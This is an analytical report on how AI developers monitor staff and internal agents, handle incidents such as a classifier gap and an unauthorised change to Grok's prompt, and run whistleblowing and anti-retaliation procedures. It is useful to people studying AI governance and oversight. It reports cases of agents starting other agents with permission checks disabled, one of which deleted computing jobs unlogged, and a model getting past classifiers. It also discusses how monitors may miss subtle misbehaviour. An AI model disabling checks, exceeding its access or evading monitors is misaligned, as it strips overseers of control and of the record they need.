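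Employees are also supposed to review what their own agents do. Claude Code usually asks the user to approve any command not on an allowlist. Anthropic considers this a weak check, because almost every command is harmless and people stop paying attention. Most users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically. An approval in the log is therefore poor evidence that the employee read the command, let alone understood what it would do. If the staff-use rules make employees responsible for what they approve, the rules should require approval rarely enough that employees can take each request seriously.

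The response to a flag can range from a note in a file to a full investigation. Anthropic says its staff consider several factors when deciding how much effort to spend on an anomaly. They are more likely to assemble a team for a major problem, and less likely to pursue a rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe. The company has not evaluated how well these investigations catch model misbehaviour. It expects them to catch blatant cases but possibly not subtle ones.

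When a person is involved, the company can act very quickly once it knows about the problem. Anthropic closed off the contractors' access to its models on the day it learned of the stolen key. The route had already been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web, so almost all of the delay was in detecting it. A company that reports only its response time leaves out the time before detection, which in this case was the longer part of the exposure.

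### OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents

OpenAI described a similar system in a March 2026 post. Over five months, it had monitored tens of millions of sessions with its internal coding agents, and the monitor had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. That is at most one per 10,000 sessions, or about 45 a week, few enough for people to read them all. The figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's because OpenAI counted sessions and Anthropic counted flags on actions. A low alert rate could mean that the agents behaved well, that the monitor missed many problems, or that OpenAI set a high threshold for an alert.

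OpenAI also said that the monitor had caught everything its staff had reported. This is useful evidence because employees had noticed those cases without the monitor's help, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If there were ten, a monitor that misses one case in ten would still have a 35% chance of catching them all. With a hundred, that chance would be close to zero. Even then, the comparison would cover only misbehaviour that people notice, and a subtle change to a long piece of code could escape both the monitor and the employee.

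Staff reports are still needed despite OpenAI's result, because they gave the company another way to check the monitor. If employees stopped reporting because they believed the software detected everything, OpenAI would lose that check just as it began to rely more heavily on the software.

In July 2026, OpenAI said it had withdrawn and later restored staff access to a long-horizon model, one that works on a task for a long time with little supervision. A company can withdraw a model from everyone while the cause of a problem is still unclear, because doing so requires no finding about any individual. But it also interrupts the work of people who have done nothing wrong. Managers will feel pressure to restore access early, so a developer would do well to decide beforehand which tests the model must pass and who has to agree.

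### Eleven months without biology classifiers

The largest control failure Anthropic has disclosed was a gap in its biology classifiers on the human feedback platforms. The gap began in May 2025, when the company first deployed models with those classifiers, and lasted until April 2026. The 133 million exchanges in that time came from about 50,000 people, an average of roughly 2,700 each.

The misapplied setting had turned off both blocking and the logging of the classifiers' flags, so nothing reached a reviewer. The company still had the raw transcripts, but nobody had a reason to read them.

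Anthropic had no configuration control to stop anyone from applying an internal setting to outside workers, and no routine test that would have exposed the mistake. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is explains how Anthropic discovered the setting. The gap ended in the same month that an outsider told the company about the stolen key, which involved the same platforms. One investigation may have led to the other, but this is a guess.

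Anthropic later screened the transcripts. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that came from neither its own teams nor red-teaming, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

This is reasonable but limited evidence that nothing terrible happened. About 378 of the flagged transcripts came from red-teaming, and these are the hardest to judge. If the 30 came from that group and five of the 378 were malicious, a random sample of that size would have missed all five about two times in three.

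Anthropic also argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of sustained contact, and that most of the conversations were short. Because the average worker had thousands of exchanges, grouping the transcripts by worker would test this argument more directly than measuring the length of single conversations.

Anthropic corrected its February risk rating and concluded that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely. It said it had disclosed the case partly so that other developers would check their own systems. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable. The other developers may have had no such gap, may not have looked, or may have looked and not published what they found.

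### The agents that nobody logged

Anthropic knows less about the case of the deleted computing jobs, although it involved one employee and far less activity. The employee's AI use was not logged or covered by the offline monitors, yet the employee could run agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The first agent started others, including the one that deleted the jobs, and these were not monitored either.

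Anthropic learned of these actions only because they caused damage. The company could reconstruct eleven months of activity by 50,000 people on the feedback platforms because it had kept the transcripts, but in this case it could not even confirm its belief that one agent had made a mistake. If the agent had quietly copied or altered something instead, Anthropic might never have known.

The outdated instructions had switched off the permission checks, but the company had also omitted a more basic control by giving access to a sensitive cluster without requiring logging. The account by ai.rud.is does not explain why the employee's use was unlogged. There can be good reasons for such an exception, as with the opt-outs for people handling user data that Anthropic described in February. Even so, exempting someone from logging should reduce what they can access, and in this case it evidently did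 not.

Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from starting without permission checks. Its monitoring has also caught later examples of the same behaviour. Anthropic reports very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started other agents with their checks disabled. Together with the cases of getting past classifiers, these made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. But the offline monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters, so a different accident on the same cluster could leave no record.

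### The change to Grok's prompt

A rule can also fail because the procedure that should enforce it is easy to bypass. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that steer its answers. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said this broke its internal policies and that the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes.

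The rule let xAI call the change a breach, but it did not prevent the change, and users of X saw the results. xAI promised to stop employees from altering the prompt without review, to publish Grok's prompts, and to have a team monitor its answers around the clock. The first measure should matter most. If the system blocks a new prompt until a second person approves it, the rule no longer depends on everyone choosing to follow it.

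Outsiders have only xAI's account of what happened. The company did not name the person responsible, and the public cannot tell whether this was a rogue act or a change someone senior wanted. An independent investigator could settle the question with a reliable log that senior staff could not edit.

### Privacy and dissent

These cases all support keeping more records, but staff have good reasons to be wary of logging because they reveal a great deal in their prompts. An employee may ask a model about an illness or how to word a complaint against a manager. An engineer who suspects that someone rushed a safety test might use an internal model to examine the data and write up her concern. If her manager can search the logs, he may learn of the concern before she has decided to report it.

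AI makes this easier, because a company no longer needs a person to read everyone's messages. For its August report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The review took 24 minutes, The Next Web reports. It was meant to make the report more honest, and it disclosed that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the risk rating. But a company with different motives could use the same kind of access to find out who had disagreed. None of the cases above shows that monitoring has silenced anyone, though people who decide not to speak leave little evidence.

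Logs can also protect employees. The Anthropic employee whose agent deleted the jobs cannot use a record to show that the agent made the mistake. Staff authorised to work on dangerous subjects particularly need a record of their approval, because their transcripts look like misuse.

The conflict is more about who may read logs than about whether to keep them. A developer could log all use of internal models and sensitive systems, but not private communications. Security staff could search the logs only for a stated reason, managers could not search them at all, and the system would record each search. Instead of exempting work with user data from logging, the developer could keep a sealed record that two people must agree to open after an incident. Someone might still steal the sensitive data in a sealed record, so it should also have an expiry date.

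British data protection law requires employers to tell workers about monitoring and to justify it, and California gives employees of larger companies the right to know what personal information their employer collects. Telling employees about monitoring helps, but those who know that the company records everything may say less. They also need a reporting channel that the people who review the logs cannot read.

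## How staff raise a concern and what happens to it

By January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading AI developers that had published a procedure for staff to report safety problems, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps people inside AI companies raise concerns. Both companies let staff report anonymously, which should appeal to those who worry that their managers can read their prompts.

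The differences between the procedures are easiest to see in an example. An evaluator tests new models before her colleagues may use them. She can't find the results of one required test for a model that staff have been using for four days. She doesn't know whether someone saved the results elsewhere, approved an exception, or skipped the test to meet a launch date.

### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI separates misconduct, such as a breach of the law or company policy, from AI safety concerns. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, and it can be valid even if nobody has broken a rule.

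An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to her manager, Compliance, Human Resources, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports in writing or by voice. Contractors may tell their contact at OpenAI, but OpenAI asks them to go to their own employer first if the matter involves no OpenAI employee and is not an emergency. The employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate". Suppose a vendor's worker sees a colleague from the same vendor using a stolen key to reach an unreleased model. Unless she considers it an emergency, she would first report it to the vendor, which cannot cancel the key and has a commercial reason not to tell OpenAI. OpenAI would do better to ask contractors to report any concern about its systems directly to OpenAI.

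OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and then passes the report to a suitable team. If the allegation is credible, investigators collect documents, interview the people involved and try to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. They then settle the outcome with a manager. OpenAI promises the person who made the report an update within 30 days of receiving it, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and tells them when the matter is resolved. The investigation can take longer than 30 days. If the allegations are serious, OpenAI may notify the Audit Committee of its board.

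OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions during research and launches, because judging them takes a lot of context. An employee who is uncomfortable with that, or thinks the issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults experts on the subject and checks whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If satisfied, Compliance may leave the decision alone. Otherwise it may escalate the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders on severe risks, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance tells the employee when the review has ended, but OpenAI sets no deadline for it.

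AIWI had warned in its feedback about the harm of leaving reporters without news, so it praised OpenAI for the two-day acknowledgement and the 30-day update. But OpenAI makes these commitments only in its procedure for misconduct, so someone who reports a dangerous model could wait longer for a reply than someone who reports misconduct such as a false expense claim.

### How OpenAI's policy changed

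OpenAI (2026) says in its announcement of the current policy that the Integrity Line dates from April 2024. The company published its first policy in October 2024, after public criticism of its non-disparagement agreements. The policy has grown from three pages in that first version to thirteen in the version of 12 January 2026.

In 2024, OpenAI set no deadlines and decided case by case whether to give feedback to the person who raised a concern. It referred concerns about business decisions, including launches, to the teams responsible for those decisions. An evaluator's objection to a launch could therefore have gone to the people who had approved the launch. In the new version, Compliance reviews such concerns and can take them to someone more senior, which is probably the most valuable change.

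AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations and considers eight of them at least partly met, including three of the five it called critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so their influence on the revised policy is unclear. One of AIWI's main criticisms was that the Legal team had too large a role, since company lawyers have a duty to protect the company, not the reporter. Compliance now coordinates the process, but staff can still report to Legal, and OpenAI lists Legal among the teams that handle possible violations.

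OpenAI's current policy is weaker than the 2024 version in one respect. It no longer prohibits personnel from trying to find out who made an anonymous report through the Integrity Line. It instead assures staff that OpenAI cannot access the metadata that would identify them, but that does not stop a manager from trying to guess who made a report.

### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a public page on the company's practices, lists three main channels for staff to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use of Anthropic's services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company has published a procedure for reporting those violations.

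AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the first public version of Anthropic's policy, from December 2025. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of implementing the scaling policy. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, held that role at the time, and reports about his own behaviour went to the company's president. The procedure covered only breaches of the scaling policy. Anthropic said that other policies, which it had not published, dealt with legal violations and other misconduct. AIWI thought outside research partners could probably use the channel too, but planned to ask Anthropic about the exact scope.

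AIWI also called Anthropic the first AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. This seems generous, because California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, took effect a few weeks later, in January 2026.

Anthropic revised the procedure internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March. According to its update log, the revision expanded the reporting channels and let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. An inquiry suits someone who is unsure whether a rule applies. It presumably does not trigger an investigation, so a formal report is the better choice for an employee who is fairly confident that someone broke a rule. The log lists no further revisions up to late May.

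This procedure has to meet the commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The May 2025 version provided for staff to notify the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously. Under version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, staff can report anonymously or by name and choose who receives the report. The options must include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

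Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, correcting any violation it substantiates, and documenting the report and its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. It also receives prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, and Anthropic may inform the public in such cases. Anthropic does not mention staff reports in its lists of changes for versions 3.1 to 3.4, so these commitments probably date from the February 2026 rewrite.

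### The skipped test at OpenAI

If the evaluator works at OpenAI, her case could fall under the procedure for safety concerns or the one for misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but skipping the test on purpose would be misconduct, and she can't tell whether anyone did. OpenAI asks people to report even when they are unsure whether something is misconduct, so she can name the test and the rule that requires it, explain that she doesn't know why it was skipped, and ask Compliance to treat the report as possible misconduct. She should then get an acknowledgement within two business days, an investigator, and an update within 30 days. If Compliance treats the report purely as a safety concern, the policy doesn't entitle her to any of these.

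An investigator would want to see the test records, the approval for the internal launch and any exceptions. The results may turn up in another folder, or someone with authority may have waived the test. If someone broke a rule, OpenAI could discipline that person, change the launch process or both. The evaluator would learn that the matter was resolved, and as much about the outcome as privacy and legal obligations allow. That may not include whether anyone was punished.

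Thirty days is a long wait when the model is already in use. If someone at Anthropic had reported a missing test on the first day of Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal-only use and received an update after 30 days, only 12 days of that period would have remained. OpenAI does not commit to restricting a model while it looks into a report. The evaluator might therefore reduce the risk sooner by asking the testing team to run the test while her report is pending.

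### The skipped test at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the evaluator would first have to establish that the scaling policy required the test. She could ask informally, but she might learn that it did not, because much of what the policy requires for internal models comes after launch. Anthropic commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. It also reviews decisions to deploy such models in its next risk report.

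A test before launch could still be binding if Anthropic had described it as a safeguard in an earlier risk report. The company commits to keeping its practices in line with those descriptions, or to tracking and reporting noteworthy deviations. So it might still have complied if it skipped the test and disclosed this months later. The evaluator's report would still be useful, because the company has to know about a deviation to disclose it.

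The test might instead come from Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it uses to comply with the California law. Anthropic describes the anonymous channel as specifically for violations of the scaling policy, so it is unclear whether staff could use it for this report. It would be simpler for staff if they could send every safety report through one channel and the company then worked out which policy applied.

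If the scaling policy does apply, the evaluator can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or choose another recipient. A minor breach might end like those Anthropic found in 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and some others lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Changing an impractical rule can be sensible, but the evaluator would want Anthropic to record the breach first.

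| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: breach of the scaling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or Integrity Line | Colleagues in normal discussions; Compliance or Integrity Line | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a board member if the report concerns the officer |
| Deadline | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update in 30 days | None | "Promptly", with no number of days |
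| Who examines it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts | Compliance, with subject experts | The officer has a duty to address reports; the scaling policy names no other investigator |
| Possible outcomes | No violation, discipline or a change of process | The decision stands, or goes to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee | No breach, or corrective action, with prompt notice to the board if the risk is material |
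| What the evaluator learns | That the matter is resolved, and the outcome within legal and privacy limits | That the review has ended | The scaling policy makes no commitment |

### When the recipient made the decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments, interprets the scaling policy and receives reports that someone has broken it. If he approved the launch in the example, he could end up judging his own decision. The arrangement is practical if someone missed the test by mistake, because the officer knows the policy well and can probably have the test run the same day, but it works badly if he knew the test was missing and accepted that.

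The evaluator can avoid the officer by choosing another recipient, but she may not know that he approved the launch. Anthropic's guarantee that a board member will receive the report applies only if the report concerns the officer's conduct, and a report about a missing test may not seem to be about his conduct. She should therefore write that he may have approved the launch. Even then, the guarantee adds a board member to the recipients but doesn't remove the officer.

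In December 2025, the alternative recipient was Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She is a board member and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. He and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk assessments. Anthropic excludes outside reviewers of its risk reports if they have family at the company, but the scaling policy has no similar rule for people who receive staff reports. A director chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a better recipient for a complaint about the chief executive.

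OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, but mentions no such check for safety concerns. Compliance relies on subject experts to judge safety concerns. If the concern is that a specialised test was skipped, perhaps only a few people understand the test, and they may include the people who skipped it. AIWI finds it unclear whether the experts come from inside or outside the company, and how independent Compliance is of Legal, HR and the executives. It also notes that OpenAI describes no separate process for misconduct by senior leaders.

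OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI made stronger claims about independence in a late 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute. All four gave the most favourable answer available, which was that the staff who handle such reports could investigate senior management on their own initiative and hire outside experts without approval. The companies were describing themselves, and their published policies do not explain how a Compliance employee would use these powers against an executive who controls her budget. A modest improvement would be to ask everyone who files a report to say who approved the disputed decision, and then to keep the report from those people.

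### Anonymity when few people know the facts

Staff can report anonymously through both companies' hotlines. OpenAI says it can't obtain metadata from the Integrity Line that would reveal a reporter's identity, and Compliance can ask follow-up questions through the same system without learning who is answering. Hotlines of this kind usually give the reporter a case number and a password to check for replies. The protection covers only the hotline itself, so if the evaluator opens it on a company laptop, the company's ordinary security monitoring may record the visit.

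The contents of a report can also identify its author. Suppose six people can open the folder where the test results should be, and two of them did so this week. Anyone with both the report and the folder's access log can narrow the likely author down to those two. The evaluator could leave out when she looked and what she found nearby, but those details would help an investigator, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to pursue a vague report.

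A careful investigator can do more than software to protect a reporter's identity. If Compliance requests the test records for the last five launches and presents this as a routine audit, its questions will not point to the person who noticed one gap. A rule against trying to identify reporters would also help, because it applies however someone tries to work out who they are. OpenAI's current policy lacks this rule. The company still forbids retaliation, but that ban does not stop someone from looking for the reporter before any punishment occurs.

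Staff in the European Union have clearer protection. OpenAI promises them that, unless the law requires it, it will not disclose a reporter's identity, or information that could reveal it, to anyone except authorised personnel without the reporter's explicit consent. AIWI notes that this consent requirement appears only in the policy's EU appendix. Elsewhere, OpenAI promises to share names only with a limited number of people who need to know them.

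### How much technical detail to include

An anonymous report can leak sensitive information. NAVEX is an outside company, and OpenAI's Integrity Line also appears to run on an outside provider's site. A developer has good reason to keep some details off such systems, such as a model's answers about pathogens or a method of disabling a monitor. OpenAI's policy gives no guidance on how much technical detail a report should contain.

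This makes it hard for the evaluator to attach evidence safely. OpenAI counts taking documents outside its IT system as theft, unless the law protects the act. If she uploads a test record from home, someone could accuse her of misconduct, and if she uploads it from her work laptop, she may reveal who she is. Asking a colleague for advice on a private messaging app could also be a breach, because OpenAI prohibits unauthorised communication channels. She can avoid most of these problems by naming the model, the test and where the results should be, and letting the investigator retrieve the record.

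But the investigator must have permission to see that record. As companies grow, they are limiting each piece of sensitive information to fewer people, which affects who can notice a problem. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions, because it considers some of the information too sensitive to share more widely. It also relies on the people who see the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. A smaller group is less likely to leak, but it has fewer people who might object, and each of them is easier to identify.

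### When disagreement becomes a closed business decision

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for reviewing safety concerns lightly. Staff at an AI developer constantly disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and Compliance cannot reopen every dispute. OpenAI asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, OpenAI holds that disagreement alone does not mean anything has gone wrong.

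The skipped test is a harder case than a difference of opinion. If the people who approved the launch did not know that the test was missing, the review should find this. If they knew and went ahead, Compliance could conclude that the right people had made an informed business decision and close the matter. But they could also have intentionally broken a testing policy, which OpenAI defines as misconduct. Compliance should then open a formal investigation, unless someone with the authority to waive the test did so. The policy does not describe how a safety concern can become a misconduct case, and adding this step would remove much of the objection to the informal review.

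An evaluator who disagrees with Compliance's decision has no stated right of appeal. AIWI criticises this and notes that she also has no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. Compliance can escalate her concern to the committee, but she cannot require Compliance to do so. Hearing appeals from every disappointed employee would swamp the committee, so OpenAI could limit them to cases in which a required safeguard was missing. Such cases should be rare and fairly easy to establish.

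At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so he may close a dispute by ruling that the policy never required the test. The board still hears about the report in its quarterly update, even if the company finds no violation. Five such rulings in a year might lead a director to ask whether the policy has become too easy to satisfy. According to AIWI, California law calls for quarterly reports to officers and directors and monthly updates to the person who reported, but OpenAI's policy commits to neither. OpenAI may do both in practice.

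### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Less is known about other developers' channels, and most of the available information comes from the companies themselves. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its policies cover breaches of its safety framework, safety concerns where no rule was broken, pressure to weaken safety standards, and misleading statements to outsiders. It also said staff can report anonymously through a technically protected system. If these answers are accurate, the policies would cover the evaluator's report. AIWI does not count Google DeepMind among the companies that have published a whistleblowing policy.

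xAI described a much narrower policy, which explicitly covers only violations of laws and regulations. A skipped test would fall outside it unless the law required the test. It might do so indirectly, because California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An evaluator would need some legal knowledge to work that out before she reported. xAI said that it accepts anonymous reports, but its policy specifies no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity.

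A survey is a poor substitute for the policy documents. Anthropic, for example, said its policies covered every category the Institute asked about, but the policy it published a few weeks later covered only its scaling policy. Unpublished policies may cover the rest, but outsiders can't check how they work.

Meta had not published its whistleblowing policy by January 2026, according to AIWI. Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, are listed on US stock exchanges, so they must let employees submit concerns about accounting and auditing confidentially and anonymously. They therefore have at least part of a system for handling anonymous reports, but the people who run it may not know what to do with a report about a missing safety test.

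### Whether staff know and trust the channels

Even a well-designed channel achieves little if staff don't know it exists. AIWI writes that many employees learn that their company has a whistleblowing system only when it is too late. This is plausible, since few people read a reporting policy before they need one, and Anthropic's staff have to choose among several channels. But AIWI gives no figure for AI companies, so the claim is best treated as an informed impression.

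AIWI gives figures on the risks of reporting internally, from cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. In 2021, 75% of successful whistleblowers there had first reported inside their company. People who had first reported internally also made up 95% of the retaliation cases that the regulator documented. The two figures cover different groups, people whose reports succeeded and people who suffered retaliation, so they can't be combined to show how much more common retaliation is after an internal report. Employers also can't punish someone for a report they don't know about, so retaliation would be more common among people who reported internally even if internal channels were well run.

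The figures come mostly from outside AI, but they help explain why insiders receive cautious advice. The National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, generally advises against using internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before reporting a high-stakes concern. The evaluator probably risks little by asking the testing team a quick question, but she should get advice before accusing a senior executive of knowingly skipping the test.

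Companies have better evidence than outsiders, but publish little of it. OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with staff reports shows that some employees report misbehaviour by coding agents. Reporting an agent is much easier than reporting a superior, so this is weak evidence that staff trust the Integrity Line. According to AIWI, Anthropic informally shared information about the use of its own reporting system during a review by METR. Even a full count of reports would be hard to interpret, because a year without any could mean that nothing went wrong or that staff were afraid to report problems.

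Anthropic has at least promised, in a statement quoted by AIWI, to verify compliance with its reporting procedure through monitoring and through internal and external reviews. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it has kept the main procedural commitments in its scaling policy. Such a review could confirm that the board received its quarterly updates, but it would not show whether staff had held back reports. To find that out, a company could ask employees in an anonymous survey where they would report a skipped test, who they think would read the report, and whether they would sign it.

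## Protection from retaliation and the right to report outside the company

An employee who distrusts the internal channel, or has used it without success, may want to report a concern to someone outside the company. She needs to know whether the company can punish her for doing so. Several disputes in 2024, most of them at OpenAI, drew public attention to this question.

### The disputes of 2024

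Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, and so risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After the press reported the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the provision on equity should never have been in the exit documents and the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the agreements. It might never have enforced the provision, but departing employees couldn't know that, and the threat alone could have kept them quiet.

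In July 2024, a letter from whistleblowers to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) became public. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, according to *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. They also alleged that the agreements made staff seek approval before telling federal authorities anything and give up any award the SEC might pay them. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports, and says it has since corrected the agreements. Even if OpenAI never meant to bar disclosures, the agreements could still have broken SEC rules, which forbid companies to impede reports to the SEC. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR over the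 wording of a confidentiality statement, although the SEC knew of nobody whom the wording had stopped from reporting.

A month before that letter became public, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories feared were still legal. They asked companies to provide an anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. OpenAI agreed that debate was important and pointed to its anonymous hotline, but the company ran the hotline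 itself, so it did not meet the request for an independent recipient.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 is harder to interpret. Press reports at the time said that OpenAI had dismissed him for leaking information. In June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent board members a memo criticising the company's security, and that the company later cited it as a major reason for dismissing him. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI replied that the concerns he raised internally and with the board had not led to his departure, and it disputed many of his other claims.

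Outsiders cannot determine whether OpenAI retaliated against Aschenbrenner without seeing the document he shared and the company's records. By his own account, he both warned the board and shared a document outside the company. OpenAI's current policy would protect the warning but could treat the sharing as misconduct. A company could use the sharing as an excuse to punish the warning, but it would face the same accusation of retaliation if it were responding to a real leak.

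In a similar dispute in January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing justifies suspicion but is weak evidence of retaliation, because senior safety staff object to launches fairly often.

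OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July of that year, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, writes that the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork helped convince lawmakers that AI staff needed new protection.

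### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI promises not to retaliate against any of its personnel, including interns and the extended workforce, for raising a concern in good faith. The promise also covers people who help a colleague raise a concern, take part in an investigation or refuse to join in misconduct. OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. A reasonable belief that turns out to be wrong is therefore still protected, but a knowingly false report is not. It is unclear whether the promise covers someone whose belief is sincere but unreasonable.

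OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, to include dismissal, demotion, harassment and less obvious treatment, such as isolating someone because they raised a concern. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". This exception is reasonable, since a person who reports a danger can still do poor work, but many disputes will probably be about whether it applies. If the evaluator who reported a skipped test received a bad performance rating two months later, she would have to show that the rating was dishonest, and her manager would have written most of the evidence.

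OpenAI treats retaliation as misconduct, so complaints about it go to the same channels and investigators as complaints about other misconduct. For some kinds of concern, including retaliation, OpenAI may contact the person who raised it 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has retaliated against them. This check is useful, but it could easily miss later retaliation, such as a smaller equity grant or a poor annual review. The investigator reports to a manager at OpenAI, but someone who distrusts that process can complain to an outside authority. OpenAI's examples include the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the National Labor Relations Board, the US agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and labour rights.

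OpenAI clearly states that personnel may go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress at any time without telling the company first. This directly addresses the 2024 allegation about prior approval. OpenAI also refers personnel to the California Attorney General's hotline for reports that the company has broken the state's AI safety law.

Anthropic's published promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the May 2025 version, the company promised to protect people from retaliation if they reported breaches of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns has no comparable promise about public criticism, but it covers many more kinds of concern than Anthropic's published procedure.

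A company's promise is also hard to enforce. An at-will employee in California may struggle to show that a policy was a binding contract, so she will usually want a statute to support her claim.

### What California's SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are large frontier developers and have extra duties. Developers seldom publish how much computing they use, so staff may not know whether the law applies to their employer. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both thresholds. But Anthropic has published a framework to comply with the law, so that count was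 probably too low.

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to *covered employees*, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model, and harm from someone stealing model weights. A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53 or, even if nobody has broken a law, a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports.

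The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The model must be able to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. LawAI points out that an attack directed by a person would not qualify under the cyberattack category, however large, and that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the threshold.

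A covered employee may make these reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress. If the evaluator tells a compliance officer about a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 might not protect that report, because the officer may have no responsibility for critical safety incidents and no authority over her. Sending the report to her manager as well would probably solve this.

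The evaluator could report a broken rule much more easily than a catastrophic danger. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. If OpenAI's framework required the missing test, she could report its absence as a violation without estimating how many people the model might kill. Otherwise, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger reached the statutory threshold, which would be hard to know without the test results.

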